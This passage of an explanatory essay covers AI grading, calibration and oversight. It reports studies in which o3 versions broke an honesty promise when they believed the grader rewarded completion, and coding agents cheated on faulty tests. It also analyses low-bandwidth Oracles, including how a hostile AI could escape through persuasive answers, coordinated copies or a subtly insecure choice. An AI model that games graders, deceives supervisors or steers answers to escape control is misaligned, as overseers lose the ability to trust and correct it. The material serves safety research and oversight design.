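A separate classifier that predicts whether the ordinary model's answer is right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07. On maths problems, it matched the new method's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The new method's main advantages are that it needs only one model and was somewhat better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. But its error on those tasks was still 0.21, which is too large for an overseer to rely on a fixed threshold, and the model sometimes gave high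 confidence to two contradictory answers.

Grading errors also distort the trained confidence. HotpotQA grading uses exact string matching, so q is the model's estimated probability that its answer will match the reference string. If a grader marks a common falsehood as correct, the Brier penalty trains the model to be confident in it.

### How a benchmark changed reported probabilities

Scoring rules affect developers too. The software for Jeff, an open decision model from Geuter and colleagues, moves uncertain yes/no probabilities to 0.199 or 0.801. They don't explain why in their description of the software, but the public JevBench leaderboard counts every yes/no answer between 0.2 and 0.8 as wrong, and the new values fall just outside that range.

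Geuter and colleagues scored many systems on their own test, OpenDecisions, with and without JevBench's rule.

| System | Doubtful answers count normally | Doubtful answers count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large, fast mode | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| StartLux-27B Instant | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Jev | 80.1 | 73.8 |

Jeff and StartLux are nearly tied when doubtful answers count normally, but Jeff leads by 5.6 points under JevBench's rule. Several other systems, including Wald-4B and Torchcast-decision-4B, also score the same either way, which suggests that they rarely or never return a probability in the penalised range.

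Geuter and colleagues don't measure how the adjustment affects calibration, but we can estimate it. Suppose 10% of a calibrated model's yes/no answers lie in this range, spread evenly. On average, the side the model favours is right 65% of the time, but the software now reports about 80%. This adds 0.015 to the calibration error on yes/no questions. Under the scoring formula that Geuter and colleagues adapted from JevBench, the extra error lowers the total score by about 0.5 points. Leaving the answers alone would lower it by about 2.2 points, because the 65% that are right would count as wrong. A developer who wants a high rank therefore has reason to accept the worse calibration.

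The adjustment raises ECE only slightly, but it removes information that is useful to an overseer. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.79 both become 0.801, so the overseer can no longer tell an answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right from one that is probably right. Anyone who uses these probabilities to decide what to review would do better without the adjustment, which can be turned off because the code is public.

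A score can also reward a useless model. A different benchmark with the same name, *JevBench* (2026), tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. A model that ignores its input and gives every option the same probability would score 89.4, higher than any real model tested, although only 39.8% of its answers would be right. *JevBench* warns readers to look at accuracy as well. Training on the consistency score alone would reward models for ignoring the question.

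### Learning what the grader wants

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

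They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and the developers preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If G is the grader, D the developers and f a style, the measure is

rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't

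A positive result means the model's choice agrees with the grader's. Most of the tests used harmless choices, such as between single and double quotation marks, where neither option was better in itself.

The documents have to cover both parties, because in early experiments with documents about only one, models inferred that the other wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test. When they tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, it identified the right target for each.

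They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed much less in comparisons without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, so the trend probably doesn't only mean that later versions were more easily influenced by documents.

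Another test had higher stakes. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. Before reading any documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion.

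Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. It raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. They also cover mainly coding tasks, and the upward trend was stronger on some tests than others. The invented documents may have favoured one party without the team noticing. But comparing otherwise similar copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs gives much better evidence of motive than reading a model's reasoning, which may not mention the grader.

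If a model learns to predict its grader, penalising bad behaviour may only teach it where the penalty applies. More varied training tasks may not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward on every task. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

### Telling agents what passes

Agents can also respond to a verdict without being trained on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

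When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, where agents could open a record of their teammates' accepted and rejected code, 33% cheated in the first round. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, by which passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Agents weren't copying teammates, because the record was still empty in that round. When agents working alone got the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

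The sentence about acceptance only described how the verdict worked, and many software projects have a similar rule. An overseer should therefore be careful about telling agents exactly what passes, even when the instructions also forbid cheating.

### Do longer rubrics help?

One way to address the weaknesses of a single verdict is to ask more questions. A rubric might contain ten yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether it answers the user and whether it cites a source, and the model is rewarded according to the share of yeses. Ten questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers instead of two, so fewer very different replies get the same set of answers.

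Adding up the answers to ten yes/no questions discards much of the information in them, because only 11 totals are possible. Suppose one of the ten questions about a medical reply is whether the dose is right. A reply with a dangerous dose and no other fault gets 9 out of 10, the same as a good reply that only lacks a citation. If the citation is easier to add than the dose is to get right, training will favour adding the citation. The developer can prevent this by giving no reward to any reply with a wrong dose, however well it does on the other questions.

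More questions also reduce random errors, but not errors that the answers share. If each answer has an error with standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of K answers has a standard deviation of

σ √(1/K + (1 − 1/K)ρ)

If the error in each answer has standard deviation σ, the error in the average of ten answers has standard deviation 0.32σ when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.74σ, and asking 100 questions would lower it only to 0.71σ. High correlations are likely when one judge answers every question and a confident tone influences all its answers. Adding a second judge may not help much, because the language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

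Some questions don't apply to every output. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, people rated whether a chatbot recovered from its errors, and they could answer "not applicable". Jev had the same option and used it for 17 of 25 conversations. It wrongly answered "no" for the other eight, of which people had labeled four "yes" and four "somewhat". A rubric that forced a yes or no would have marked down chatbots that made no error to recover from. Using that rubric as a reward could even encourage a chatbot to make small mistakes and correct them.

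Rubrics have a good record as a way of grading. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which a simple rubric-based grader did at least as well as more complex methods in several fields. It also lists known weaknesses of model judges, including a preference for long answers and for their own output, both of which a model in training could exploit. In Guo and colleagues' tests of Jev, splitting one judgement into several yes/no answers and combining them by rule made Jev worse at detecting misbehaviour, so more questions aren't always better even for grading.

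The problems should be greatest when a model is trained on rubric scores, but none of these studies did that. A developer who does can keep a few questions out of the reward and ask them only after training. If the answers to the rewarded questions improve and the others don't, the model has probably learned the rubric rather than the task. The held-back questions have to stay out of later training as well, because they stop being an independent check once they affect the reward.

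## The low-bandwidth Oracle: limiting what an answer can do

Limiting an AI to a short list of answers makes its outputs easier to score or act on, and can also limit how much it influences the people who read them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2017 for Oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. A low-bandwidth Oracle picks its answer from a small fixed list, so even a very capable and hostile one can't write a persuasive message. In theory, this gives good protection for a single question with a carefully chosen list. The protection weakens quickly as people ask more questions, and it fails if one of the options is dangerous to act on.

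### Naming one of 1,000 stocks

Armstrong makes a pessimistic assumption about the Oracle's motives. Suppose an Oracle's only goal is a good score, which a person types in after checking the answer. The Oracle would score best if it controlled the keyboard, so it has a reason to write whatever would persuade a reader to release it. It could also gain from influencing readers without escaping. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an Oracle with a lot of freedom in its wording may phrase a prediction so that its effect on readers makes it come true.

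Armstrong's example of a selective Oracle, an earlier name for much the same design, picks the stock that will rise most over the next year:

1. People write a list of 1,000 stocks.
2. The Oracle names one of them. It can't ask for clarification or add a comment, and it has no other connection to the outside world.
3. After a year, people rank the 1,000 stocks by how much they rose and enter the rank of the one it named. The Oracle's goal is to make this number as small as possible.
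4. The episode ends, and people reset the Oracle before they ask anything else.

The rank is enough to score the Oracle, so nobody has to define a true or helpful answer. But the rank depends on what people do with the answer. If they buy the stock and push up its price, the Oracle gets credit for the rise. A stock that would have ranked first if nobody had known the answer might rank only tenth once people act on the answer, so the Oracle has to allow for their reaction.

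Armstrong's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can write at length but gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, a random device hides the answer, and a program later compares it with what happened. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the Oracle then has no incentive to influence its readers, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens when they read the answer. The drawback is that its answers describe a world in which nobody read them. The low-bandwidth Oracle still has an incentive to manipulate its readers, but very limited means of doing so.

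### The argument for safety

The argument works only if every answer on the list is safe. Being safe on average isn't enough, because if a single answer would lead to the Oracle's release, the Oracle will choose it. What people do after reading an answer must also be safe. A company's name can't manipulate anyone, but investing in the company could be harmful if it is building a dangerous technology.

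The Oracle also must not write the list itself, because it could put a message in the options. People can write the list, or a simple program can generate it. *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015) suggests letting online users submit answers and having the AI choose the best.

Finally, the Oracle must not be able to coordinate its answers with its own later answers or with those of other Oracles, because answers that are harmless separately can form a dangerous message together. Armstrong therefore makes each question a separate episode and assumes that the Oracle cares only about its score in that episode.

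A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the two designs, asked whether this simply assumes that the AI will cooperate. Armstrong replied that designers choose the Oracle's reward and can make it episodic. That is a good answer for an AI whose goal designers can write down, but a weaker one for a model that acquires its goals in training. In the discussion of *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 competition offering $1,000 for good questions to ask Oracles, one participant noted that a system that optimizes only its own score and one that gives equal weight to its copies' scores could be nearly impossible to tell apart in tests.

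If all three premises hold, the worst the Oracle can do is give the least safe answer on a list of safe answers.

### Counting bits

The length of the list limits how much information an answer can contain. An answer from N options carries at most

log₂ N bits

An answer that picks one of N stocks carries at most log₂ N bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 stocks. It carries less if readers could partly predict it. With k answers, there are N^k possible sequences, so the maximum is k log₂ N bits.

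The count has to include everything the Oracle can vary.

| What the Oracle can vary | Possible messages | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or silence | 3 | 1.6 |
| A probability with two decimals | about 100 | 6.6 |
| One of 1,000 stocks | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| One of 1,000 stocks, at any second within ten minutes | 600,000 | 19.2 |
| Two choices from 1,000 stocks | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

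If a hostile Oracle can choose when to answer, the timing can help it nearly as much as a second answer would, so the system should release every answer at a fixed time. A probability is more useful to an overseer than a yes or no, but it also gives the Oracle more possible outputs to choose from.

Bits can be turned into a limit on risk. Armstrong points out that a program that picks a stock at random would give each answer with a probability of exactly 1/1,000. Let r_i be the chance of a disaster if people receive answer i, and suppose they would act the same way whether it came from the Oracle or the random program. The most dangerous answer can't be riskier than all the answers put together, so

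risk with a hostile Oracle ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N = N × risk with a random answer

If a random answer has a one in 10 million chance of causing a disaster, a hostile Oracle choosing among 1,000 answers can raise that chance by a factor of at most 1,000, to one in 10,000. Each extra bit in the answer doubles this limit. If the Oracle makes two such choices, there are a million possible pairs, so the limit is a million times the risk from a random pair, which gives no protection unless random pairs are extremely safe.

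Splitting a question between Oracles can undo the protection of a bandwidth limit. Suppose people consider 5 bits safe, which allows 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. This works if they can check the first half before running the second Oracle. For example, engineers looking for a software fault could ask the first Oracle which of 32 modules contains it, confirm that the module is faulty, and then ask the second Oracle which of the module's 32 parts to inspect. But if they can check only the complete answer, the two Oracles could each supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

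### Spelling out a program one bit at a time

A common objection is that yes-or-no questions can extract any text. Someone could ask the Oracle for a program, then ask whether the first bit is 1, whether the second is, and so on. In another version, the Oracle answers honestly until people trust it, then uses its answers to lead them through a harmful plan. At 10 bits per answer, about 800 answers add up to a kilobyte, enough for a short program or a persuasive message.

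This objection is to the premise that answers can't be coordinated. It also shows that vetting "yes" and "no" separately is not enough, because the combined answers form a text that the AI in effect wrote and nobody vetted. One reply is that nobody has to ask such questions. People can also fix all their questions in advance, so that no answer influences the next question, and reset the Oracle every time. These precautions help protect careful people from a hostile Oracle, but they don't help against a user who wants the harmful program.

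Resetting may not be enough either, because copies of an AI might coordinate without communicating. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran into this problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), where he tried to get a mathematical proof safely out of a hostile AI. The AI gives its proof to a filter, a program that checks it and tells people only whether it is valid. People ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until the AI finds one. They then ask whether there is a proof of that length that starts with 0, with 10, with 101, and so on. A new copy of the AI answers each question, and people destroy any copy that doesn't produce a proof.

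If every copy produces a proof whenever it can, people get the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short. The AI cannot influence which proof that is, even if the proof is millions of symbols long. The AI's influence therefore depends on how many different messages it could have sent, and a long message can be safe if it is the only one that could have passed the filter.

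Christiano later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Suppose the shortest proof has 900 symbols, and a longer one with 1,000 symbols hides a message that would persuade a reader to release an AI. If every copy pretends it can't find a proof shorter than 1,000 symbols, people's questions will lead them to the longer one. People will destroy the copies that pretended, so the plan works only if the copies value something else above their own survival. Commenters argued that copies could agree on such a plan just by predicting one another. Christiano had assumed that each copy would put avoiding its own punishment first, but conceded that nobody knew how to prove that a rational AI would do so.

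A single answer chosen from N options can convey at most log₂ N bits, whatever the AI wants, but the bits add up over many answers, so short answers aren't safe in unlimited numbers. An overseer who relies on this limit should therefore keep a running total across all the questions about a project, rather than restart from zero after each reset.

### One choice between two respectable designs

Another objection is that even one bit can do serious harm. It came up in a debate about a related design, from Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024). Fischer lets the Oracle write its own answer but accepts the answer only if it is in a randomly chosen subset of all possible answers. Suppose a billion plans would do the job and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A subset with one in a million of all plans would contain about 1,000 that work and have only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing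 a dangerous one.

A critic imagined asking such an Oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database, and the Oracle could reasonably choose either MongoDB or PostgreSQL. The critic considers MongoDB less secure because of its history of unsafe default settings. An Oracle trying to escape would choose MongoDB and give honest reasons, such as its flexibility, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the plan.

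This is an objection to the premise that every option is safe. If half of all workable plans have a security hole, about half of those in the random subset will have one too, so the restriction doesn't help. Fischer replied that people should use these systems only for goals that most acceptable answers achieve safely. That is sensible advice, but following it requires knowing which ordinary-looking answers are unsafe, which the reviewer of the database plan didn't know.

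Another reply was that the critic had given the Oracle more than one bit of influence. If the restriction leaves only two complete plans, the Oracle can't change the database in either of them. Suppose each plan has a 50% chance of using the insecure database. A hostile Oracle can pick an insecure plan unless both are secure, so the chance of ending up with one rises from 50% to 75%:

1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75

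If people ask directly which of the two databases to use, the chance rises from 50% to 100%. Both results fit the rule that one bit can at most double the risk. Doubling hardly matters for a flaw that occurs in one plan in a million, but the rule offers little protection when the risk is already high, because it limits only how much the Oracle can multiply that risk. The best defence is to compare the options' consequences before asking, and to keep decisions about the Oracle's own security off the list.

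The same is true of an AI judge that allows or blocks actions. A hostile judge can do harm by approving one critical action, without sending anyone a message.

### What people can still ask

The limits that make a low-bandwidth Oracle safer also prevent users from asking it for an idea that isn't on the list or discussing what a question means. A longer list helps, but each extra bit in the answer doubles the number of options to vet. At one minute per option, vetting 1,000 options takes about 17 hours, while vetting a million takes over eight years of full-time work.

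Entrants in Armstrong's contest had to say how long an episode would last and how people would score the answer by its end. Scoring is difficult when there is no known right answer, as in Armstrong's example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The Oracle names one project, people fund it and another chosen at random, and the Oracle is rewarded if its project does better over the next year. A project that would beat 90% of the others has a 90% chance of earning the reward, so the Oracle does best by naming the strongest one.

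According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), two entrants shared the prize for low-bandwidth questions. One, William_S, proposed using the Oracle to criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible problems with the plan, and the Oracle picks the one most worth investigating. They spend equal time on that problem and a randomly chosen one, and reward the Oracle if its choice proves more useful. A hostile Oracle can avoid naming the one fatal problem in a list of 30, but a random choice would have found it only one time in 30. The larger danger is that people assume a problem is harmless because the Oracle did not pick it. They may also reward ideas that merely seem insightful, a risk that Armstrong acknowledged in reply to a similar entry.

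The other winner, Wei Dai, proposed asking the Oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The Oracle would name a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. The police would search it, and the Oracle's reward would depend on how serious the crime was. Dai described this as a way to run a "minimally intrusive police state". Dividing the Earth's surface into squares 10 metres wide, with ten places to look in each, gives about 50 trillion possible answers, too many for anyone to vet one by one. Each answer would carry about 45 bits, more than four separate picks from a list of 1,000 stocks.

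Dai also suggested having the Oracle point to the worst bug in a program by naming a line of code and a type of error. Experts would search there and score the answer by how serious a bug they found. This suits the design well, because people can check the answer quickly and the Oracle doesn't write the repair. Another of Dai's questions asked which action on a human-written list would have the best consequences. A participant objected that if one option would stop a dangerous AI from taking over, and that AI would give the Oracle the highest possible reward, the Oracle would recommend a different option.

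That problem is smaller when the answer can't affect the event. One entry has the Oracle predict whether a large earthquake will strike a given area within a set period. The Oracle gets 1/p − 1 points for a correct "yes", loses 1 point for a wrong "yes", and gets nothing for a "no". Answering "yes" therefore raises its expected score only when the chance of an earthquake is above p. With p = 0.1, for example, a correct "yes" gets 9 points, and the Oracle breaks even at a 10% chance. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks work the same way. People choose the threshold by setting the reward, and a one-bit answer gives them a usable warning.

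In a more ambitious entry, the Oracle names the neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster and can choose any combination of them. With 1,000 neighbourhoods there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so one answer could carry 1,000 bits, as much as 100 stock picks. Limiting the Oracle to one neighbourhood would reduce this to about 10 bits.
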